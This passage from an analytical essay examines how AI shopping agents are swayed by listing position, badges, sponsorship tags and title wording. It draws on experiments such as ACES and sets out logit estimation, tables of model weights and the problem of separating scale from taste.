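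An experimenter can show an agent the same pair in both orders without the agent remembering the earlier trial, so there is less need to infer which choices are consistent. The assumption that an influence pushes all choices in the same direction can easily fail if researchers pool different models. When Buecheler and colleagues added "Only a few left in stock" to one of two equally priced headphones, GPT-4o chose that product in 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet in 19%.

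The assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences is a bigger problem. Goldin and Reck point out that it fails when people make the same mistake in every frame. With an agent, the preferences that matter are also the user's, not the agent's. An agent that always buys the most expensive lamp is consistent but would serve most users poorly. If a genuine frame reverses an agent's choice between two lamps, the agent must have chosen the worse lamp for the user at least once, unless the two were equally good. An observer who doesn't know what the user wants can't tell in which frame it did so.

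### Four kinds of influence

Some influences are **pure presentation**. If a shop lists lamps in random order, a lamp's position is no evidence about the lamp, so β* is zero. If position still affects the agent's choice, that is the least disputable kind of susceptibility, provided the agent has no reason to think the order means something.

Buecheler and colleagues put "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other. They treat the two wordings as different forms of the same information, but GPT-4o strongly favoured the first. Fisher considers a test from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, under which two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the chooser, on reflection, would regard them as describing the same problem. GPT-4o could compare the descriptions because it saw both. Fisher doubts the test, however, because seeing two descriptions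 together may change how a reader interprets each one.

The two sentences also differ slightly in content, because some buyers neither keep a product nor return it, but give it away or throw it out. If nine in ten keep it, at most one in ten returned it, but if one in ten returns it, fewer than nine in ten may have kept it. Read literally, the first sentence is slightly better news, though hardly enough to justify a large response. The phrases "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" are closer in content, and GPT-4o was indifferent between them.

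Best-seller claims, expert endorsements and platform badges can all be evidence of quality. Buecheler and colleagues accept that the effect of such a cue combines information with presentation and does not by itself show an irrational bias. GPT-4o's response to endorsements depended on their relevance. "Recommended by audio experts" had a strong effect on choices of headphones and almost none on choices of coffee machines, whereas "Recommended by coffee experts" did affect choices of coffee machines. A sensible buyer would make the same distinction, but GPT-4o's response could still be too large or too small.

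Suppose, as an invented example, that lamps with a best-seller badge turn out to be 0.1 stars better after a year's use than unbadged lamps with the same price and rating. If the user's interests justify a weight of 2 per star, the justified weight for the badge is 0.2. An agent that gives the badge a weight of 0.8 has an excess of 0.6. If the agent would buy a lamp 10% of the time without the badge, the justified weight would raise that to 11.9%, but the agent's actual weight raises it to 19.8%.

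ACES and ABxLab assigned their cues at random, so the cues carried no information about quality in those experiments. The agents had no way of knowing this, and in real shops a badge may well indicate quality. Randomisation therefore gives a clean estimate of β, but β* has to be estimated from data on real products, such as returns and long-term ratings.

**False claims.** An agent can give a best-seller claim exactly the weight that a true one deserves and still buy the wrong lamp because the seller lied. Bernheim and Rangel would not count such a choice as evidence of the agent's preferences, because the agent misperceived the options. They compare it to American visitors in Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car.

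The agent may still be at fault for believing the claim. A sentence that any seller can write deserves less weight than a badge that only the platform can award, and it deserves none if dishonest sellers use it as often as honest ones. Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness as their ethical criterion and stipulate that every cue in their trials is true. But the agent reads the same text whether a cue is true or false, so it would give a lie that it cannot check the same weight they measure.

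### Three hard cases

In ACES, the "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to buy a product. The tag accurately discloses that a seller paid for promotion. If sponsored lamps are as good as others with the same price and rating, penalising them is an error, and it makes the agent less likely to choose the best lamp whenever that lamp has the tag. But the penalty could be reasonable if the agent also favours lamps near the top of the page because shops tend to put good ones there. The tag would then indicate that the seller paid for the lamp's position, which makes the position weaker evidence of quality. Sellers would find the penalty hard to exploit because they can't normally attach the tag to a rival's listing, but a platform that controls the tags could exploit it easily.

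List order is the textbook example of a frame, but many platforms try to rank by quality. Suppose two lamps look equally good on the page, but the platform also knows their return rates and puts the better one first 70% of the time. An agent that takes the first lamp gets its user the better one in 70% of cases, while an agent that ignores order does so in 50%. If the platform starts selling the first place, and the seller of the worse lamp usually outbids the other, taking the first lamp gets the user the better one less than half the time. The agent puts the same weight on position in both cases, but that weight is a susceptibility only in the second. One way to distinguish inference from susceptibility would be to tell the agent that the order is random and see whether the weight disappears. If it persists, it can't be justified as an inference about quality from the ranking.

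A photograph that adds furniture to a room is harder to classify because it may change what the user thinks they are getting. If the user is booking a hotel and the desk in the picture is not in the room, the photograph is a false claim. If the user is renting an unfurnished flat and the listing discloses that the furniture is digital, the furniture does not change what the user is getting. A sofa of ordinary size might still be useful for showing scale, but preferring the flat because the sofa is stylish would be a susceptibility. Image experiments are designed to avoid this ambiguity by keeping the product identical. It is fairly easy to separate a lamp from the scene around it, but for a room the analyst has to look at what the user is paying for.

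### The user's goal as a benchmark

All of these judgements depend on β*, and a vague instruction leaves β* undefined. Buecheler and colleagues told the agent that a customer wanted to buy a certain kind of product and asked, "Based on the two options shown, which would you recommend?" They did not specify the customer's budget or priorities. Without these, there is no correct weight even on price, because a student and a hotel chain would trade price against quality differently, and the correct weight on popularity is even less certain.

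A user's stated goal can determine which influences on a choice count as manipulation. In the two-lamp example, lamp A costs $6 more than lamp B and has 0.2 more stars. If the user says that an extra star is worth $40, the extra 0.2 stars are worth $8, so A is the right choice. If the user values a star at $20, they are worth only $4, so B is right. Under either goal, the right choice doesn't depend on the lamps' positions.

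Judged by the first user's goal, the agent in that example chooses the wrong lamp 62% of the time when A is second and 33% of the time when A is first, which averages to about 48% over the two orders. The error rate would also be about 48% if the agent put no weight on position, because the lamps are nearly tied and the random term decides many of the choices. The position effect therefore hardly changes the number of errors when the order is random, but it lets the seller of lamp B raise the error rate to 62% by getting B listed first. An overall error rate doesn't show this, so a test of susceptibility has to compare errors across frames.

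A benchmark also reveals the consistent mistakes that the economists' methods miss. If the user asks for the cheapest lamp with at least four stars and the agent buys a more expensive one however the lamps are ordered, the agent has made a mistake that no frame caused. If the agent buys the right lamp until another lamp gets a badge, and then buys that one, the badge caused the mistake.

Giving an agent a precise goal can change the behaviour being tested. In ABxLab, for example, user descriptions greatly changed how far agents followed cues. An agent with an exact rule to apply may ignore a badge that would sway it if the user had asked for "a nice lamp", and many real requests are closer to that vague one. An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by giving the agent the vague request and scoring its choices against goals collected separately from the user, but the agent will then make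 some errors because it had to guess what the user wanted.

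## Estimating all the weights at once: the ACES shopping experiments

ACES gives its agents a vague request, so it has no benchmark for judging their purchases. We can still use it to estimate β, the weight an agent actually gives each feature. Allouah and colleagues estimate ten of these weights together for each of three models.

The ACES shop stocks fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. Each category has eight listings taken from Amazon, for a total of 64 products. With 500 randomised pages per category, there are 4,000 pages per agent, and the estimates use between 3,756 and 3,953 of them, depending on the model.

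### The utility equation

The utility of product j in trial i is:

U(i, j) = β_pos·x(i, j) + β_tag·t(i, j) + β_price·ln price(i, j) + β_rating·rating(i, j) + β_reviews·ln reviews(i, j) + θ(j) + ε(i, j)

The position term x contains four indicators, for the top row and for columns 1, 2 and 3. A listing in the top row and second column gets the row weight plus the column 2 weight. Only differences in utility matter, so the bottom row and column 4 have no indicators and their weights are set to zero. The tag term t contains one indicator each for "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and the scarcity notice.

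Price enters as a logarithm, so equal percentage changes have equal effects on utility. A weight per dollar would not work for both toothpaste and washing machines. For a product with a small market share, the weight on log price is also roughly its price elasticity, so with a weight of −1.6, a 1% price rise reduces the product's sales by about 1.6%. The number of reviews also enters as a logarithm, so going from 100 reviews to 200 adds as much utility as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

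The term θ(j) is a product fixed effect, a constant for each product that stays the same in every trial. It captures the effect of everything the experiment never changed about that product, such as its brand, title and photograph. The model needs these constants even though prices vary randomly, because the experiment randomizes only the factor that multiplies each product's own Amazon price. A lamp that normally costs $60 stays expensive on most pages, and it may also look better made than a $15 lamp. Without fixed effects, the price weight would include some of that appeal, and the agent would seem less sensitive to price than it is. Fixed effects prevent this by basing the weight on how often the agent chooses the same lamp at different prices.

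Because the fixed effect θ(j) combines the effects of a product's title, brand and photograph, the estimates cannot show which of them attracts the agent.

If an agent never buys a product, the product's fixed effect has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as the estimate falls. The product then provides no information about the other weights and drops out of the estimation. This seems to have happened to 15 of the 64 products when Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in a text-only version of the experiment. Its estimates use 24,500 listings from 4,000 pages, exactly the number that the other 49 products would supply. Each of the 15 would have had the "Overall Pick" badge on about 60 pages, apparently without ever being bought. The weights therefore describe how cues affect products that the agent would buy at least sometimes.

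### The estimates

The table gives the weights from August 2025, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.344 (0.041) | 1.045 (0.046) | 1.224 (0.046) |
| Column 1 | −0.264 (0.057) | 1.122 (0.061) | −0.297 (0.065) |
| Column 2 | −0.742 (0.061) | 0.019 (0.065) | 0.557 (0.058) |
| Column 3 | 0.162 (0.054) | −0.013 (0.066) | 0.416 (0.059) |
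| "Sponsored" | −0.263 (0.067) | −0.248 (0.072) | −0.135 (0.068) |
| "Overall Pick" | 1.897 (0.072) | 0.802 (0.083) | 1.060 (0.077) |
| Scarcity notice | −0.342 (0.098) | −0.105 (0.099) | −0.076 (0.094) |
| Log price | −2.190 (0.080) | −1.612 (0.083) | −1.623 (0.079) |
| Rating (per star) | 5.388 (0.218) | 8.300 (0.269) | 4.913 (0.218) |
| Log reviews | 0.501 (0.023) | 0.739 (0.026) | 0.415 (0.023) |

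It is safer to compare weights within a column than across columns, because the three models may differ in how random their choices are.

All three agents favour cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. If a product sells 10% of the time, an extra tenth of a star raises that to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doubling the number of reviews multiplies the odds of a sale by 1.3 to 1.7. The scarcity notice, meant to hurry buyers, had no measurable effect on two of the agents and made the third less likely to choose the product.

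The "Sponsored" tag lowers a 10% selection rate to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These estimates hold position fixed, but sellers usually buy ads to get a better position, so an ad can still be worth buying. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a listing from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to the log-odds of a sale and the tag subtracts 0.135, so the ad nearly triples the odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move adds 0.344 and the tag subtracts 0.263, so the ad raises the odds by only about 8%.

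### Moving a listing across the page

If all eight listings were identical except for their positions, these weights would give the following selection rates.

| Agent and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
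| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

The best position on the page depends on the agent. The top-left corner is by far the best for GPT-4.1 but only fourth best for Claude Sonnet 4. If a shop sold its top-left slot as the premium position, the advantage to the buyer of that slot would depend on which agent visits.

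Claude Sonnet 4 buys the bottom-right listing 4.5% of the time. Moving that listing to the top row and second column adds 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781 to its utility, which multiplies its odds by 5.9. The formula for adding a cue then gives a new selection rate of about 22%. But the listing that held the better position also has to move. If the two listings are identical apart from position and swap places, the sum of the exp(V) terms stays the same, so the selection rate itself rises 5.9-fold, to 27%. This is five points higher because the other listing has moved to a worse position.

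### The price of a badge

The weights also allow a conversion into money. Multiplying a product's price by λ changes its utility for Claude Sonnet 4 by −1.623·ln λ, and adding the "Overall Pick" badge raises it by 1.060. The two cancel when ln λ = 1.060/1.623, so the seller can raise the price by

exp(1.060/1.623) − 1 = 92%

and sell as much as before. A $30 lamp could go up to almost $58. The corresponding figures are 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A move from the bottom row to the top is worth 113% for Claude Sonnet 4, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and would be worth slightly more in practice because it pushes a rival down.

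These premiums are large compared with the price changes in the experiment. The random factors raised fewer than 2% of prices by 92% or more, so an estimate that large depends heavily on the assumption that utility is linear in the logarithm of price even at the edge of the data.

Dividing by the rating weight instead gives a more cautious reading. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge is worth 1.060/4.913, or about 0.22 stars. The agent's response to the badge would be about right if badged products in a real shop were 0.22 stars better than their ratings suggested and the agent's weight on stars suited the user. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, badged products would have to be 0.35 stars better. ACES has no data on whether real badges are that informative.

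### Text-only lists

A position effect on a screenshot could come from how the model processes images. Some shops may also stop showing pages to agents and send them product data directly. Allouah and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a ranked list in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The list contained the same titles, prices, ratings, review counts and tags, but no pictures.

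Position still affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4's weight for first place was 2.010 relative to eighth, and its weights fell almost steadily down the list. With identical products, it would buy the first about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, with a weight of 1.078, and had smaller positive weights for third and fifth. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place most, with a weight of 0.677, but its standard errors are around 0.2 because it had only 100 trials per category.

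The tags had much more effect than they did on the page. "Overall Pick" raised the selection rate from 10% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4, 56% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Sponsored" cut it from 10% to 1.8% for GPT-4.1. Part of this could be because the models chose less randomly overall, since the weights on price and rating mostly grew too. But "Overall Pick" also became more valuable relative to price. By the same calculation as before, it was worth a 168% premium for Claude Sonnet 4, up from 92%, and 178% for GPT-4.1, up from 65%.

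One possible reason is the format. In an example from Allouah and colleagues' slides, the list marks each tag as true or false for every product, which makes a badge harder to miss than in a screenshot. The instructions also differ. On the page, the agent has to explain its reasoning before it chooses, while in the list version it has to give the product number first and a brief reason afterwards. Since language models write from left to right, the agent in the list version chooses before writing any comparison of the products. The experiment changed the format and the instructions together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

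### Telling the agent to ignore position

In September 2025 the team reran the page experiment with a sentence telling the agent not to be influenced by a product's position and to judge only on the title, price, ratings, reviews and "perhaps tags". The top-row weight fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Allouah and colleagues describe the change as statistically insignificant for the first two models, but by their own standard errors it was significant for Claude Sonnet 4. Its top-row weight fell by 0.21, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The instruction therefore probably had a small effect. Being in the top row still multiplied the odds of a sale by 2.8, compared with 3.5 before.

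This result bears on whether the agents use position as evidence of quality. An agent that had been deliberately treating a high rank as a recommendation could stop when instructed not to use position as a criterion. Most of the weight on position remained, which suggests that little of it came from deliberate inference of this kind. However, the agent was not told that the order was random, so this is not quite the right test.

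A third prompt kept the instruction about position and added that the user was price sensitive, which had far more effect. Claude Sonnet 4's weight on log price went from −1.740 to −5.644, and GPT-4.1's went from −1.586 to −9.243. Claude Sonnet 4's weight on the "Overall Pick" badge fell from about 1 under the default prompt to −0.010, and GPT-4.1's fell to 0.089. Neither of these badge weights is distinguishable from zero.

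The effect of position also shrank, but how much remains depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4's top-row weight of 0.602 still multiplies the odds of choosing a product by 1.8, so position matters a good deal between products with similar prices. But the top row is now worth a price premium of only 11%, down from about 105% under the default prompt in the same month. Gemini 2.5 Flash's weight changed sign, to −0.206, which means it slightly favoured the bottom row.

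### Model updates

In the September runs with the default prompt, the weights for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had hardly changed since August. Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row weight had risen from 0.344 to 0.659, although the model name was the same.

A larger change came when Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study. In trials that only shuffled positions, the top-row weight rose from −0.071, a slight preference for the bottom row, to 0.586, a preference for the top row. The best-selling lamp changed from one brand to another, and one Fitbit model lost 25 percentage points of market share, although the products had not changed.

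In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which have since been replaced by newer models as well. They report effects in the same directions as before: position preferences that differ between models, a penalty for sponsorship, a large gain from platform promotion, and a preference for cheaper and better-rated products. They give no coefficients, so readers cannot tell from the poster whether the weights have become smaller.

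### When one listing is plainly the best

Another part of the study comes close to testing whether a position effect makes an agent buy a worse product. The team made all eight listings identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, and counted buying any other listing as a failure. An agent that picked at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | 0.1 stars higher |
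|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, although Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating more often than its predecessor. In some failures, the agent explained its choice as if all the listings were the same. In others, it noted the better offer but dismissed it, for instance by preferring the "standard price" or attributing the discount to a display error.

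The estimated weights predict these results poorly. With a log-price weight of −1.623, a 10% discount adds only 0.17 to a product's utility. Among eight otherwise identical listings, this implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the discounted one about 15% of the time, but it did so every time. The weights also imply that it would choose the higher-rated listing about 19% of the time, but it did so 71% of the time.

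The random term in the main experiment probably reflects, in large part, how hard it is to trade off products that differ in many ways. When eight listings are otherwise identical, there is nothing to trade off, so even a small advantage can decide the choice. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about manipulation, because although Claude Sonnet 4 strongly prefers the top row, that preference never led it to pay 10% more for an identical product. The position weight describes how position affects choices when no product is clearly best, as on most real pages.

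### Sellers who rewrite their titles

Titles never changed in the main experiment, so their influence can't be separated from the fixed effects. Allouah and colleagues tested titles separately by having GPT-4.1 write new ones on behalf of the seller. For each category and each buying agent, they first ran 200 trials with the original listings in shuffled positions, then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. GPT-4.1 received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and suggested a new title. Its instructions prohibited invented features and irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new title, keeping the same shuffled orders.

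The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a standard error of about 1.3. Most of the rewrites had no clear effect, but six of the 24 produced significant gains, ranging from 9 to almost 24 points. Chance alone would normally produce fewer than six significant gains in 24 tests.

A small edit to the mousepad's title raised the product's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. The old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector". The new one began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad" and put "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front. The same edit raised the share by about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

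It is unclear how much of this counts as susceptibility. The old title already had nearly everything in the new one, including the dimensions, so a 22-point gain looks like a response to wording. But "Large" and the early mention of the material might make the product easier to identify, which would help a user who wanted that kind of product. The gains are also changes in share, so they can't be used as weights for wording. The comparison has no neutral rewrite, which would have shown whether any new title does better.

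### What the design leaves out

The equation has one set of weights for all eight categories, so it makes the strong assumptions that an extra tenth of a star adds as much utility to a washing machine as to a tube of toothpaste, and that the top row matters equally for both. The experiment is large enough to relax these assumptions by estimating the weights separately for each category. Each estimate would use 500 pages instead of about 4,000, so standard errors would be nearly three times as large. For Claude Sonnet 4's top-row weight, the standard error in a single category would be about 0.13, which is still small enough to show whether the effect is there.

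The choice model adds the row and column weights together, so being in the top row adds the same amount in every column. If GPT-4.1 favors the top-left corner specifically, part of that preference will show up in the estimates for the bottom-left listing and the rest of the top row. Three more weights would give each grid position its own value, as the text-only analysis does for each list position.

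The main estimates come from one generic prompt, and the price-sensitive prompt shows how much a single sentence can change them. Allouah and colleagues also excluded reasoning models and switched off explicit reasoning in the others, arguing that shoppers want quick answers. The agent sees one page and says what it would buy. In their slides, they add that it does not read reviews, scroll, go back and forth between products or know anything about the user.

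No people took part in the experiment, so it cannot show that the agents are easier to sway than the users they stand in for. Allouah and colleagues point out that human shoppers also respond to rank and badges, and that the agents' price elasticities, between −1.6 and −2.2, are broadly similar to published estimates for people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models with human field data over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people, and a low rank deterred them less from inspecting a listing. ACES has no inspection stage because the agent sees the whole page at once, and its position effects arise when the agent compares the listings.

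### Publishing choice profiles

Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or outside evaluators publish a choice profile for each shopping agent. It would list the agent's weights on position, tags, price, ratings and reviews, measured on standard pages and data feeds. Most public leaderboards rank agents on tasks with a right answer, unlike choosing a lamp for a stranger. With a profile, users and regulators could at least see what an agent responds to and compare one release with the next.

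Sellers would read the profiles too, and could use them to choose which badge to pursue or which slot to buy. But sellers can already run such experiments, while most users can't. The harder problem is that weights depend on the model version, interface and prompt. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4's weight on the "Overall Pick" badge was 1.06 on a page, 2.54 in a text list, and about zero on a page when the user was price sensitive.

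## Scale: why raw coefficients cannot be compared between agents

A logit weight is the product of how much a feature matters to an agent and how consistently the agent acts on what matters to it, and the two cannot be separated from choices alone. Claude Sonnet 4's weight on the badge was 2.4 times as large in the text list as on the page, but the model's weight on log price also grew, by a factor of about 1.6. Much of the increase was therefore common to both features, so the larger weight does not mean that the badge mattered 2.4 times as much.

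Suppose agent A has a weight of −2 on log price and 1 on a badge, while agent B has −4 and 2. Both agents would accept a 65% higher price (exp(0.5) − 1) for a lamp with the badge. But if two lamps are otherwise tied, adding the badge to one raises the chance that the agent buys it from 50% to 73% for agent A and to 88% for agent B.

The reason is easier to see if the utility equation includes the size of the random term:

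U(j) = V(j) + σ·ε(j)

Here ε(j) is a standard Gumbel draw and σ sets how large the noise is. Dividing every option's utility by σ doesn't change which option has the highest total, so the choices stay the same. With μ = 1/σ, the logit formula becomes:

P(j) = exp(μ·V(j)) / Σ exp(μ·V(k))

The factor μ is the scale. If V is a weighted sum, the formula contains only the products μβ₁, μβ₂ and so on. An agent with underlying weights of −2 and 1 and a scale of 2 has the same choice probabilities as one with weights of −4 and 2 and a scale of 1, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them. Analysts therefore set μ to 1 and report the products as weights, as Allouah and colleagues do when they assume standard Gumbel errors. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it. In the 2009 edition of his textbook, Train gives the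 example of commuters in two cities. If unrecorded factors vary more in one city, its coefficients will be smaller even if commuters in both cities have the same tastes.

### Which difference counts as susceptibility

The table shows how often agents A and B buy a lamp that costs more than an otherwise identical one, with and without the badge.

| Price premium | A, no badge | A, badge | B, no badge | B, badge |
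|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 41% | 65% | 33% | 78% |
| 65% | 27% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 6% | 32% |
| 200% | 10% | 23% | 1% | 8% |

Both agents reach a tie at a 65% premium, but B's choices change more sharply around that point. At a 20% premium, the badge adds 46 percentage points to B's chance of buying the lamp and 24 to A's. At a 200% premium, it adds 7 points for B and 13 for A, because B rarely buys at that premium.

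If susceptibility means how far a badge moves an agent's choices, B is more susceptible except when the lamp is very overpriced. If it means how much of the user's money the agent would give up for a badge, the two are equally susceptible. The first definition has the advantage of describing what a seller can achieve. But it would count an agent that chooses completely at random as perfectly resistant, since no badge could move its choices, even though that agent would be useless to its user.

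A comparison between agents therefore needs both a ratio of weights and a change in choice probability. The ratio, such as a price premium, shows how an agent trades a cue against something the user cares about, and scale cancels out of it. The change in probability, measured from a stated starting point, shows how much the cue affects purchases. A raw weight is a poor substitute for either. If a new release of an agent differs only in being more consistent, all its weights grow, and a published choice profile of raw weights would make it look both more biased towards the top row and more careful about prices.

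### Telling scale from taste

If two agents differ only in scale, one agent's weights equal the other's multiplied by a single constant. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, turned this into a test. The analyst fits a separate model to each agent's choices, then fits a joint model to both sets, with shared weights and an extra parameter for the ratio of the scales. If the joint model fits much worse, the agents differ in more than scale. If it doesn't, the analyst can then test whether the scales are equal.

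The ACES estimates fail the first part of this test. GPT-4.1's weight on log price is 0.99 times Claude Sonnet 4's, its weight on ratings is 1.69 times as large, and its weight on the "Overall Pick" badge is 0.76 times as large. No single multiplier fits all three ratios, and the differences between them are too large to be sampling error.

It is still unclear which taste differs. GPT-4.1 may care 69% more about ratings and about the same about price, or it may care equally about ratings and 41% less about price, with a scale 1.69 times as high. Both explanations fit the same choices, and in both GPT-4.1 gives more weight to ratings relative to price.

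Language models can differ greatly in scale. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between two gambles, repeating each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They fitted a choice model with one parameter for risk attitude, one for probability weighting, and separate parameters for how deterministic choices are over gains and losses. When the prompt stated the odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar risk attitudes (0.81 and 0.93, where 1 is neutral) and similar probability weighting (0.84 and 0.89), but their determinism parameters for gains were 815 and 27. Comparing raw coefficients would make this difference in determinism look like a thirty times stronger preference for money.

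The same study shows how easily an analyst can mistake scale for taste. In one version of the model, the 360 human participants had a risk parameter of 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion. In the other version, their risk parameter was 0.87, close to the values for most of the language models, and the humans differed instead by choosing nearly at random over losses. The two versions fitted the data about equally well. Pooling the participants also hides consistent disagreements between them, as with the 30 people in ABxLab, and so makes their choices look more random than they are.

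### Temperature as the size of the noise

When a language model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word), the noise has a known source. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that machine-learning researchers call the raw scores "logits", although softmax itself has the form of a logit choice model.

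Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the match is exact when a model must choose by writing a single token, such as "A" or "B". Let u(i) be the score of token i and τ the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Softmax gives:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(k)/τ)

Their proposition is that this is the choice rule of a random utility model with

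U(i) = u(i) + τ·ε(i)

where the ε(i) are independent standard Gumbel draws. This has the same form as the equation with σ, with the scores as systematic utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. A program can also sample this way in practice. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that adding fresh Gumbel noise of size σ to the scores and taking the highest total is the same as sampling at temperature σ.

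If agents A and B both chose with a single token, they could be the same model run at different temperatures. Doubling agent B's temperature from 1 to 2 would halve its price and badge weights from −4 and 2 to −2 and 1, matching agent A's. B would then appear half as sensitive to both, even though its scores had not changed.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used this result to measure attitudes to risk. In June 2026 they tested twelve models without extended reasoning, seven with public weights and five proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation and asked for a one-letter answer. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The assumed utility of a portfolio was

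V = m − r·R

where m is the expected return, R is the standard deviation squared plus the return squared, and r measures risk aversion. A model's score for a portfolio was then assumed to be κ·V plus a constant shared by both options. The factor κ converts utility into score units.

For the models with public weights, the researchers could read the scores directly. They took the score of A minus the score of B, then swapped the portfolios and measured the gap again. Half the difference between the two gaps removes any constant advantage for the first option. They then fitted a linear regression to this corrected gap:

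corrected gap = κ·Δm − κ·r·ΔR

The coefficient on the difference in return is κ, and r is the negative of the second coefficient divided by the first. Temperature does not affect κ or r, because the model computes the scores before applying it.

The proprietary models' scores were hidden, so the researchers asked each question repeatedly, usually 20 times for this part of the study, and counted the answers. They estimated a logit by maximum likelihood:

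log-odds of A = a + (κ/τ)·Δm − (κ·r/τ)·ΔR

The constant a absorbs an average preference for the label A. This method recovers only κ/τ, so κ would be unknown if the provider kept the temperature secret. Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1. The risk parameter r is a ratio, so temperature cancels out of it.

All twelve models were risk averse, with r between 0.003 and 0.011. The scale κ varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. Because κ varies, ranking models by how often they choose the safer option can give the wrong order of risk aversion. Llama 3.1 8B is more risk averse than Gemma 2 9B, with an r of 0.0091 against 0.0079, but its κ is lower. If both models chose between a portfolio with a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation, the fitted equation predicts, ignoring position effects, that Llama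 3.1 8B would choose the safer portfolio 57% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 80% of the time.

Access to the scores removes the need to assume a distribution for the noise, but it does not fully separate taste from scale. Because the equation for V fixes the coefficient on return at 1, κ measures the model's weight on return. A model with a high κ might put more weight on both return and risk, or it might have larger scores for everything. The values of κ are also not quite comparable between the two methods, because anything the utility equation leaves out goes into the regression's residual when scores are observed, but acts as extra noise when choices are sampled and tends to shrink the estimated κ.

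The researchers also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow preset utilities, then tested the copies on new menus. When the target values of r were 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046. For three copies trained to have scales of 1, 2 and 4, the estimates were 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. The method therefore works when the utility equation is right.

A ratio that is free of scale can still depend on the prompt. When a compact list of figures replaced the full sentences, r fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.0091 to 0.0002 for Llama 3.1 8B. These had been the two most risk-averse models in the study.

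### Agents that write before they choose

A shopping agent usually writes a lot of text before it buys. In ACES, the instructions require an explanation before the purchase, so softmax is exactly equivalent to the logit model for each token but not for the purchase. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* gives the general formula, in which the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it, and each text's probability is a product of softmax terms.

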